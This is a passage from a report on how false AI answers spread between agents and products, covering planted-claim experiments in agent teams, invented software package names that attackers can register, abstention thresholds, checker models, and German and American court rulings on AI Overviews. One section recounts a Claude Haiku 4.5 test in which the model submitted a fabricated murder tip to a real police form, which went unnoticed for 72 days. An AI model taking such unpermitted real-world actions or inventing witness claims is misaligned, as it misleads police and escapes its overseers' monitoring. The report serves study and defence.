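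The planted claims spread further when the agents had more contact. The error rate was 9.1% when the agents formed a ring, 12.6% when they all read one another and 13.9% in a network with a few highly connected agents. It also rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. A company that adds agents to catch mistakes could therefore also give a false claim more ways to spread.

Jamshidi also compared mixed teams with teams that used one model throughout, which bears directly on the argument against monoculture:

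| Team of six agents | Error rate with planted claims |
|---|---|
| All DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.8% |
| All Qwen3.8-Max | 10.4% |
| All GPT-5.3 | 14.8% |
| Two of each | 11.8% |

The three single-model teams average 11.3%, so mixing models brought no visible benefit. Using the best model for every agent helped more. This fits the evidence that models from different vendors share many errors, but mixing models was also unlikely to help much here because the false claim came from outside and all the agents read the same text. It is more likely to help when a model makes an error on its own, since another model may have learned the right answer.

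Jamshidi's defence reduces the influence of agents with poor records, excludes the worst ones and checks claims against outside evidence. It cut the mixed team's error rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. When he randomly altered 30% of the checker's decisions, the rate rose to 11.9%, about the same as without the defence.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave their agents different jobs and measured different things:

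| | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues | Jamshidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Planted | Natural | Both |
| Each agent's job | Use earlier work to complete a task | Improve an earlier answer | Answer again after reading others |
| Measure | Whether the planted text or claim appears | Similarity to reference facts and a model's judgement | Share of claims that are wrong |
| Result | Spreads to most agents | Score falls, accuracy slips | Stable if natural, grows if planted |

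The agents' tasks are probably one reason for the difference. Improving an answer includes finding its mistakes, but an agent writing code for a finished design normally takes the design as given. The coding agent in the payment example had no reason to check whether the old interface was gone.

The subject of a claim matters at least as much. All the models in the attenuation experiment learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent could recognise an earlier one's mistake. But a model's weights don't contain information about whether a company moved a data source last week. Claims are therefore most likely to cascade when no agent can check them from memory, as with internal company facts, recent events and obscure details.

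Using several models instead of one could explain part of the attenuation, but Jamshidi and colleagues did not run their main experiment with three copies of the same model. They also planned runs with planted errors, which would have helped settle this, but their paper has no table of results for those runs.

### Software packages that do not exist

Coding tools can turn a false answer into an action within seconds. Programmers usually download packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding tool may recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an agent may then run the command that installs it.

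*We Have a Package for You!* (Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. Nearly 20% of the recommendations were for packages that did not exist, and the models invented more than 205,000 different names. The average rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024. Current ones probably do better, but the 2026 study of Rust crates found that models still invent package names.

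Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Random mistakes would rarely produce the same name twice, so many of these inventions are consistent outputs of a model. A model that serves many coding tools can therefore give the same nonexistent name to unrelated customers. Switching models will often help, but not always, since different models invented some of the same names in the Rust study.

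An invented package name is almost harmless at first, because the registry has no such package and the installation fails. That failure is a better check than another agent's opinion because it comes from outside the conversation. But registries let people publish new packages under unused names, so someone who notices the same invented name recurring can register it. The installation command then works, and the user's computer downloads whatever that person published.

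Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security firm Lasso, tested this safely in 2024. Several models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. A real tool had that name, but it came as part of a different package. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name, and it had more than 15,000 downloads within three months. That isn't the number of people who installed it, because companies also copy packages automatically. But the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public research projects included the package, so the fabricated answer had entered human documentation, where other people and other agents could find it.

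An agent may be more exposed than a programmer who reads the package name before installing it. The programmer might notice that the package is a day old or has no documentation, while an agent with permission to install software may install it as one step among hundreds, unless its developers have added a check before installation.

### A false tip in a murder case

An agent can also put a falsehood directly into someone else's records. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that it sells to businesses and developers. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model filled in and submitted.

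Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip's text from Anthropic's report. The tip offered possible information about the case, followed by "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and the name of a street that appeared on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. Like the surgeon's biography with another man's criminal record, the tip attached an invention to a real detail that made it more believable.

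In the tip's cautious wording, the writer "may" have information and only "recalls" seeing someone. These hedges imitated a careful witness who did not exist, and did not express a model's doubt about a fact. The tip was fabricated whether or not a later reader kept the hedges, though removing them would have made it sound firmer.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A person would probably have understood without being told that submitting a false murder tip is harmful. The model may have made the serious mistake of treating a real form as a practice exercise, where entering sample text would be sensible.

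The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among several kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

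This was one incident in an unusual test, so it isn't evidence of how often agents send false information through forms. But it shows that a single agent can start a cascade. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective would have read it next, with no sign that the witness was a program.

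## Technical measures that could contain a false answer

A spam filter stopped the false murder tip before a detective could read it. Developers can also have a product decline to answer, check its answers before anyone sees them, or withdraw answers that have already gone out. No measure stops false answers from every source, and one that reduces a model's own inventions may do nothing about a claim copied from a false page.

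### Declining to answer

A product can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and withhold the answer if the estimate falls below a confidence threshold. In the invented example below, a model can answer 802 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its confidence is realistic, so answers it rates at about 80% are right about 80% of the time.

| Lowest confidence at which the product answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Accuracy of answers given |
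|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 198 | 0 | 80.2% |
| 50% | 900 | 123 | 25 | 86.3% |
| 75% | 700 | 49 | 151 | 93.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 317 | 97.0% |

A threshold of 50% blocks 75 wrong answers and only 25 right ones. Raising it from 75% to 90% blocks only 34 more wrong answers but another 166 right ones, or about five for each error avoided. That trade-off might be acceptable in a tool that calculates drug doses, but probably not in a trivia game.

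Products that share a model may therefore need different confidence thresholds for answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that training a model to abstain ties it to a single answer rate, which every product built on it would inherit. If separate software estimates the model's confidence and decides whether to answer, each product can set its own threshold.

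The simplest method is to state the confidence threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, but small models follow it badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. When t was 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

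The models evidently reacted to the wording, not the threshold. Without the extra line, they abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, the threshold barely affected whether they answered.

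Larger models do better, though not reliably. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, a one-point rise in confidence offset about a one-point rise in the threshold, as it should under the rule. Moon cites a less encouraging result for GPT-4o, which declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Moon also notes that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored lower than a program that never answers.

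Scores on tests that penalise wrong answers have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive net score when Artificial Analysis launched the first version of its factual test, and the best scored 13. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis, and the best score on the revised test is now 67. Some of that gain comes from models knowing more facts, so it overstates how much better they have become at declining to answer.

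A developer can also choose a cut-off that limits the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to do this with a set of questions whose answers are known. The developer measures the error rate at each possible cut-off, calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be, and picks the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. If 10 of 500 answers above a cut-off were wrong, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.4%, so a developer with a 3% target would need a stricter cut-off.

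The promise holds only while users ask the kind of questions the developer tested. When Moon set an external threshold on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at t = 0.75 than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

Thresholds also miss wrong answers that a model rates as certain. Some of gpt-4.1's wrong answers came up in at least 80% of its attempts, and a model that had just read four pages about bixonimania would probably rate its answer highly. Products with the same weights are likely to be overconfident about the same claims, so an error that gets past one product's threshold may get past the others' too.

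### Topics without an Overview

Google also withholds AI Overviews for some kinds of search. According to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), it tries not to show them for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics and may leave them out for breaking news. It also limits them where the web has little reliable information, as was the case with bixonimania. In an earlier post, *AI Overviews*, Google said it aimed not to show them for hard news.

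In practice the limits are loose. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian study of more than 17,000 results pages from the spring of 2025, in which nearly half of the political and news searches produced an Overview. In Xu and colleagues' American sample, collected a year later, the rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found Overviews for 97.0% of 499 English queries, and for at least 90% in every topic, including health. The studies' queries differed too much to show a trend, but Google clearly doesn't exclude health.

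The best evidence that withholding removes bad answers comes from Overviews that Google wrote and then hid. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found 157 of these in the code of results pages for 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. About 16% of hidden Overviews had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of visible ones. When a Featured Snippet appeared on the same page, 31% of hidden Overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of visible ones. The hidden Overviews often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content, so Google may have hidden some for their subject rather than for being wrong.

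Xu and colleagues are more doubtful. Across 19 topics, they found no significant relationship between how often Overviews appeared and how well the cited pages supported them, and they conclude that topics with few Overviews aren't necessarily safer. But with so few topics, their correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The data also include only the Overviews that Google chose to show.

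Withholding can be uneven. Gülen (2025) reported in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries* that Google showed no Overview for a search about whether Donald Trump had signs of dementia, but did for similar searches about Joe Biden and Barack Obama. Users see only a notice that an Overview "is not available for this search". The ADM+S Centre notes that they can't tell whether Google found too little reliable information, had a technical problem or made a deliberate choice.

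A warning inconveniences the user less than a missing answer, but it also does less to contain a false one. Google says that Overviews on many health and money questions tell people when to seek expert advice. In the baby care and pregnancy audit, 89.4% of the visible Overviews didn't suggest consulting a professional. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports the Guardian's criticism that Google doesn't make such warnings prominent enough.

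Withholding an Overview also doesn't stop related models from answering in other products. Google says AI Mode answers far more queries than Overviews do, and a user who gets no Overview can ask the Gemini app. To contain an error in a shared model, a company would have to apply the restriction in every product that uses the model.

### A second model as checker

A developer can have a second model check each answer and block any it classifies as false. This requires another model run per answer, and the checker also blocks some correct answers by mistake. In the following example, the first model gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them false.

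| | Checker's misses are independent | Checker shares half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to catch | 500 | 500 |
| Passed because the checker makes the same error | 0 | 250 |
| Missed for other reasons (10% of the rest) | 50 | 25 |
| False answers that reach users | 50 | 275 |

With shared errors, the checker lets through 275 false answers instead of 50. Adding a second checker with the same strengths and weaknesses would cut the 50 to 5, but it would leave more than 250 of the 275. If the first checker also rejects 5% of the right answers, users lose 475 right answers, more than twice the number of false answers it catches in the right-hand column.

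It is reasonable to assume that a second model would share half of the first one's errors. Chen measured a correlation of 0.46 between different developers' models. At that correlation, a second model with a 5% error rate would be wrong on about 49% of the first one's errors, though not always with the same wrong answer. A checker can avoid some of this overlap by comparing the answer with its cited pages instead of relying on memory, but it will then approve errors that come from those pages.

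### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers had the same hope for independent checking decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from one specification, and a voting system accepts the majority result. The system is very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

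Students at two American universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers, Knight and Leveson, told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with the output of another program that had already been through several million tests.

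Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. One California program failed on all 323 cases that one Virginia program failed on. Knight and Leveson counted any error in a program's 241 results as a failure, so two programs that failed together could have given different wrong results, and comparing them might still have exposed some of the errors.

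About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation could apply to language models too, because developers who use the same benchmarks may fix and miss the same faults.

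The experiment used small programs, one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming needs care and is less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

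Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can show that programs in extremely reliable systems fail independently. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a developer would need about three billion runs without a joint failure, which would take 95 years at one run per second.

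Some systems used a second program only to detect disagreement. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. An AI product could similarly decline to answer when two models disagree. This would catch errors that the models don't share, without anyone having to decide which model was right.

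The high cost of writing several programs used to limit the method. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to produce. However, if one model writes all the versions, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Several models from one dataset

Independent checks would be easier to obtain if developers could use one dataset to train several models that fail separately. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, from November 2026, Cohen and colleagues work out when this is possible. They consider a developer who trains k accurate yes-or-no models on one dataset, and ask how often all k are wrong about the same person.

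If a single model has a chance q of being wrong about this person, the chance that k models trained on separate datasets are all wrong would be q^k. For three models and q = 5%, that is 0.0125%.

The main theorem applies to learning methods that are stable in a particular sense, called pointwise replicability. Training uses random choices, such as the order in which a model sees the examples. Suppose a developer trains twice with the same random choices but on two different samples of people. The method is replicable if the two models agree about any given person with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, the developer can then train k models on a single dataset, with fresh random choices for each, and the chance that all of them are wrong about the person is at most

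(2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets that the developer might have drawn.

For each set of random choices, the proof starts with the usual answer, meaning the one those choices give on most datasets. Because q is small, the usual answer is wrong for at most a share 2q of the random choices. On a typical dataset, at most a share √ρ of the random choices give a different answer from their usual one. A new model can be wrong only if its usual answer is wrong or it gives a different answer, so its error rate is at most 2q + √ρ. The k models make their random choices independently, so their error rates multiply.

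If q is 5% and ρ is 0.0001, the bound for three models is 0.11³, or about 0.13%. This is about ten times the figure for separate datasets but far below the 5% for one model. The bound holds for 99% of datasets, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the other 1%, however many models the developer trains.

The amount of data needed for stability grows at least roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million in this example. Collecting three separate datasets takes only three times the data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend doing that unless a developer wants replicability for another reason. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining when retraining helps than as a method to follow.

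They also prove that no method can always make up for missing data. In the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ. Reducing that chance from 1% to 0.01% would only double the data needed, but the new data must be an independent sample that could include the missing cases.

An appendix covers models that share a pretrained base, the case closest to AI products. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes any product built on it wrong half the time on a certain question, while products built on the other nine are always right. A product with a randomly chosen base is then wrong 5% of the time. Three products with separately chosen bases are all wrong 0.0125% of the time (0.05³). If they share a base, they are all wrong 1.25% of the time (0.1 × 0.5³), a hundred times as often. Cohen and colleagues note that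 repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix such a blind spot.

The work is theoretical. The researchers leave text-generating models to future work, and nobody has shown that training large language models is replicable in the sense the theorem requires.

### Checks that are not models

A lookup or a calculation doesn't depend on a model's weights, so it can catch errors that every model shares. It works best for claims with a definite form.

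| Claim | Outside check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A software package exists | Package registry | Somebody has registered the invented name |
| A court decided a case | Case-law database | The case is real but doesn't support the argument |
| A child needs a certain dose | Calculator | The model entered the wrong weight or formula |
| A man plays for a football team | The team's official roster | The roster is out of date, or lists a man with the same name |

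A registry lookup takes a fraction of a second. A company can also guard against someone registering an invented name by rejecting very new packages or letting its agents install only from an approved list. Programmers then sometimes have to wait for a useful new package.

CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, has a citation lookup tool that a law firm can use to find cases that don't exist before it files a document. Somebody still has to read the cases that do exist, because an accurate quotation can come from the losing side's argument.

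Giving a model a calculator prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't correct wrong inputs. For a drug given at 15 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 12 kilograms needs 180 milligrams. If the model supplies a rate of 150 milligrams per kilogram instead, the calculator will return 1,800 milligrams. The model also has to identify when a calculation is needed, unless the developer has written a rule that forces one.

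A missing record is harder to interpret than a contradictory one. A team's roster is complete, so a missing name is strong evidence that the man doesn't play for the team. But a medical classification may not yet include a new disease, and many of the references that Zhao and colleagues couldn't match turned out to be real. A product that blocked every unmatched claim would suppress many true ones.

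A shared database can also spread errors. If an official record gives the wrong date, every product that consults it will repeat the mistake, and their agreement will be little evidence that the date is right. However, one correction to the record can reach all of them.

Many answers can't be checked this way. No registry lists the right response to a child's bump on the head. The closest source is a medical guideline, which someone has to interpret for the particular child. Forecasts, people's motives, most facts about private individuals and events of the last few minutes can't be looked up either. The Philadelphia police couldn't have looked up whether a witness had seen a man on a street. For such questions, a product can decline to answer, show where the claim came from or refer the user to a person who knows.

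### Releasing and reversing an update

Gradual release is already common. Google tested AI Overviews in Search Labs, its programme for experimental features, before releasing them widely, and it first offered AI Mode to paying subscribers who opted in. A small release limits how many people see a new fault and gives the company time to notice it.

A staged rollout catches broad faults much better than obscure falsehoods. Suppose Google first gives an update to 1% of the 2.5 billion people who use Overviews, or 25 million people. If one in 100,000 asks a question that now gets a false answer, 250 people will see it. If each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that Google receives even one report is about 22%. An update that made the model guess more often on every subject would show up much more clearly in complaints and automatic tests.

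Fixed model versions, which already exist, let a customer test an update before switching to it. A company that depends on particular facts can keep a list of questions with known answers and test both versions on it. This takes staff time at every update, and it won't catch errors on questions outside the list.

Suppliers can also reverse an update, as OpenAI did within days of updating GPT-4o. A rollback quickly removes a new fault from every product that takes the supplier's latest version. But it brings back any errors the update fixed, and it doesn't correct answers that people have already received.

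Companies can withdraw an answer without changing the model. In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The Guardian had found that the Overviews gave many numbers but didn't account for differences such as age and sex, which could lead someone with liver disease to delay treatment. Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate".

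Google removed AI Overviews only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded questions could still produce an Overview. Blocking a phrase is quick, but it doesn't change the model or its sources, and people can ask the same question in many ways.

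### Labels and recalls

Today, source labels appear mainly on the screen where an answer is first shown, and even there they can change. In October 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that some Overviews on desktop computers lacked the heading that identifies them, although the mobile versions still had it. Nine days later, *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google seemed to be testing a desktop layout without the card of source links.

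A claim could carry a label that records the page or model it came from, the model's version, the date and any doubt about it. An agent could then judge the claim by its source, and the labels could show when two products' matching answers came from the same page. The record-keeping defence that Xie and colleagues tested does part of this within one team of agents. Labels that pass between companies are still largely a proposal. Every program that handles a claim would have to preserve its label, and anyone who retyped the claim or took a screenshot could lose the label.

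Another proposal is to recall false answers that have already spread. This would work somewhat like a food recall, in which the producer knows which shops received a bad batch. An AI supplier would need a record of which model version gave which answers, a way to recognise the same claim in different words, and a way to notify the products and agents that received it. Those records would contain people's questions about their health, money and families, so keeping them would create a privacy risk.

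Scientific publishing already has a form of recall, but it is slow. The medical journal Cureus took 16 months to retract the article that cited bixonimania, and a retraction doesn't reach every copy of an article. Agents should be easier to notify than readers, since their software can log each message they receive. But if an agent has already acted on a false answer, somebody will also have to restore the deleted code or ask the police to discard the tip.

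## Legal and regulatory measures

When a company rents a model, only the supplier can change the weights to fix a fault, and the supplier may never hear about it. The law could give either company a reason to act. In the best-known ruling so far, the court didn't have to choose between supplier and customer, because Google had both built the model and displayed the answer.

### A scam warning about the wrong company

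In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Another Overview six days later added surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages to the list. Both cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and didn't mention the publisher.

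The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar Overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Google later showed different text, telling readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

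On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is an interim injunction, so the publishers only had to make their case credible. They did so partly with a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies named in the Overviews.

German law distinguishes between directly causing an infringement and only contributing to it. The Federal Court of Justice treats an ordinary search engine as a contributor, which must act only after it learns of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its AI Overviews. It argued that they summarise other people's pages, and that readers can see the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. It also pointed to bad reviews of the publisher, and argued there was no risk of repetition because the disputed text no longer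 appeared.

The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they answered the question in their own words, with their own structure and advice, and connected the publisher to companies that none of the linked pages connected it to. It also reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court compared readers of an Overview to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A complete but false statement there can mislead them even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. Browsing data from the Pew Research Center suggest that hardly anyone checks them.

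The court also worried about people who would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publisher couldn't sue the websites, because they had never made the claim about it, and under the search-engine rule Google could ignore any falsehood that wasn't obvious. This argument is convincing for claims that a model invents or assembles from unrelated pages, but weaker for copied claims, because the injured person can usually sue the original author. Even so, the injunction also covers complaints that may have come from customer reviews, because Google had reworded them and couldn't show that they were true.

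LG München I did not decide whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. The court held that the duty to check extends beyond obvious violations, since Google can compare its text with the cited pages without contacting their authors. According to the patent law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), this holding may matter more to search companies than the ruling on whose words the Overviews are.

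The publishers won only part of their case. The court did not stop Google from claiming that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it considered the claim too harmless to make Google prove it. It also rejected their challenge to the claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts, because it found this claim in neither Overview. However, the last line of the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, contains nearly the same words.

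Google said it would appeal the ruling. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes the company's view that the case is about "specific and narrow errors" and not the way Overviews work in general. That describes the facts fairly, but much of the court's reasoning would apply to almost any Overview, since they all answer questions in their own words.

The order covers only these claims in AI Overviews, so if they appeared in the Gemini app or a customer's product, the publishers would probably have to complain again. Google couldn't rule out that the text would return in Overviews, so the court still saw a risk of repetition.

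### Perfume imitations in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled for Google against a perfume company that belongs to a cosmetics group. The company objected that Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. The court decided that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, which EU trademark law requires for infringement. It also rejected a claim under unfair competition law because Google and the perfume company don't compete.

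| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False claims about a publisher | Brand names in lists of imitations |
| Relation to the sources | Central claim appeared in none of them | Text summarised them |
| How users see the text | As a complete answer from Google | As a new format for search results |
| Google's influence | Only Google can influence the algorithms | Google doesn't steer the content |
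| Outcome | Publishers mostly won | Google won |

The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the Berlin texts largely stayed within their sources while the Munich ones went beyond them. The legal tests also differed. The perfume company had made clear that it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a complaint, so the Berlin court didn't consider what Google must do after receiving one.

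The courts seem to disagree about Google's influence on which sources an answer uses. LG Berlin II found that Google has none, which is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of how its systems rank pages and choose links. The Munich court's description is more accurate on this point, but that doesn't mean every summary should count as Google's speech.

Competition law is another possible route. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court would, under certain conditions, treat a false AI text as an illegal obstacle to competition. This could help businesses that lose customers because of an AI Overview, but not patients who receive bad advice.

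### Defamation suits in the United States

American courts have put more weight on what the reader believed. In May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found out that the accusation was false and never published it. The court considered ChatGPT's warnings about errors and found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any damage.

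Warnings didn't help Google in Munich, but that case and the Georgia one also differ in their facts. The Georgia court knew of one reader, who hadn't been fooled, whereas an AI Overview can reach many readers who have no reason to doubt it.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 in a case closer to the German one. An Overview had falsely said the company was facing legal action by the state's attorney general, who had in fact sued other solar companies. Wolf River claims it lost customers as a result, which is the kind of damage Walters couldn't show.

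Google may also have a defence in the US that it lacks in Germany. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for information someone else provides. Courts have not settled whether this covers text generated by a model. A court that regarded an Overview as Google's own words would probably not apply the protection, while one that agreed with the Berlin court might.

### When the model is rented

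If a pharmacy's chatbot runs on a rented model and states the wrong dose, the Munich reasoning applies only partly. Customers would see the answer as the pharmacy's, but the pharmacy has no influence over the model's weights. It could still be liable, because the German rule on stopping an infringement doesn't require fault. To obey an order to stop, the pharmacy could filter the answer, change the chatbot's prompt or switch to another model, though the new model might make the same mistake.

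Most cases about rented or embedded chatbots have been against the company that customers deal with. Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that the airline later refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", according to Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

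A court document published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW describes a German case against a cosmetic clinic over a fabricated chatbot answer. In April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot whether the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, although the clinic's website had never presented them as medical specialists. A supplier could have put the same tendency to say yes into hundreds of other clinics' chatbots, but a case against one clinic would correct only that clinic's chatbot.

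Some laws could apply to a model's supplier as well as to the companies that use the model in their products. California's AB 316 prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The law doesn't make suppliers or their customers automatically liable. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or were only partly at fault. For example, a supplier could argue that a pharmacy using its model had changed the prompt, and the pharmacy could argue that it couldn't inspect the model's weights.

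A copyright case offers another argument for holding suppliers responsible. Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian government's law database, summarises a Munich judgment holding the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they control what it produces. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt is not enough. The defendant, OpenAI, both supplies the models and runs ChatGPT, so the court did not need to separate the two roles. The case is on appeal.

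The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with suppliers more directly. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer and, in some cases, from the maker of a defective component, which could include a model. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not harm to reputation. It also excludes information itself, such as the content of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a false drug dose from a chatbot counts as a product defect or as excluded information.

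### What suppliers must tell their customers

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

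A voluntary code of practice, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model, with details such as its size, release date, accepted inputs and the origin of its training data. If a customer needs more information to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, the provider should normally supply it within 14 days.

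The form is useful to a company choosing a model, but it does not serve as a defect notice. A supplier that learns its model repeatedly produces the same false drug interaction has no clear duty under the form to warn every customer. A customer might ask about known errors, but it would have to suspect one first. Requiring suppliers to recall false answers would take a separate rule.

The Act also gives injured people little recourse. LG München I noted that it offers them only a complaint to the market surveillance authority, alongside whatever remedies already exist. Grünecker finds support for the Berlin approach in another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, because it doesn't treat providers as having authored every output. That is weak support, since there is no reason for a code about labels to settle who is liable for a false statement.

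### Whether a false answer is a reportable incident

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
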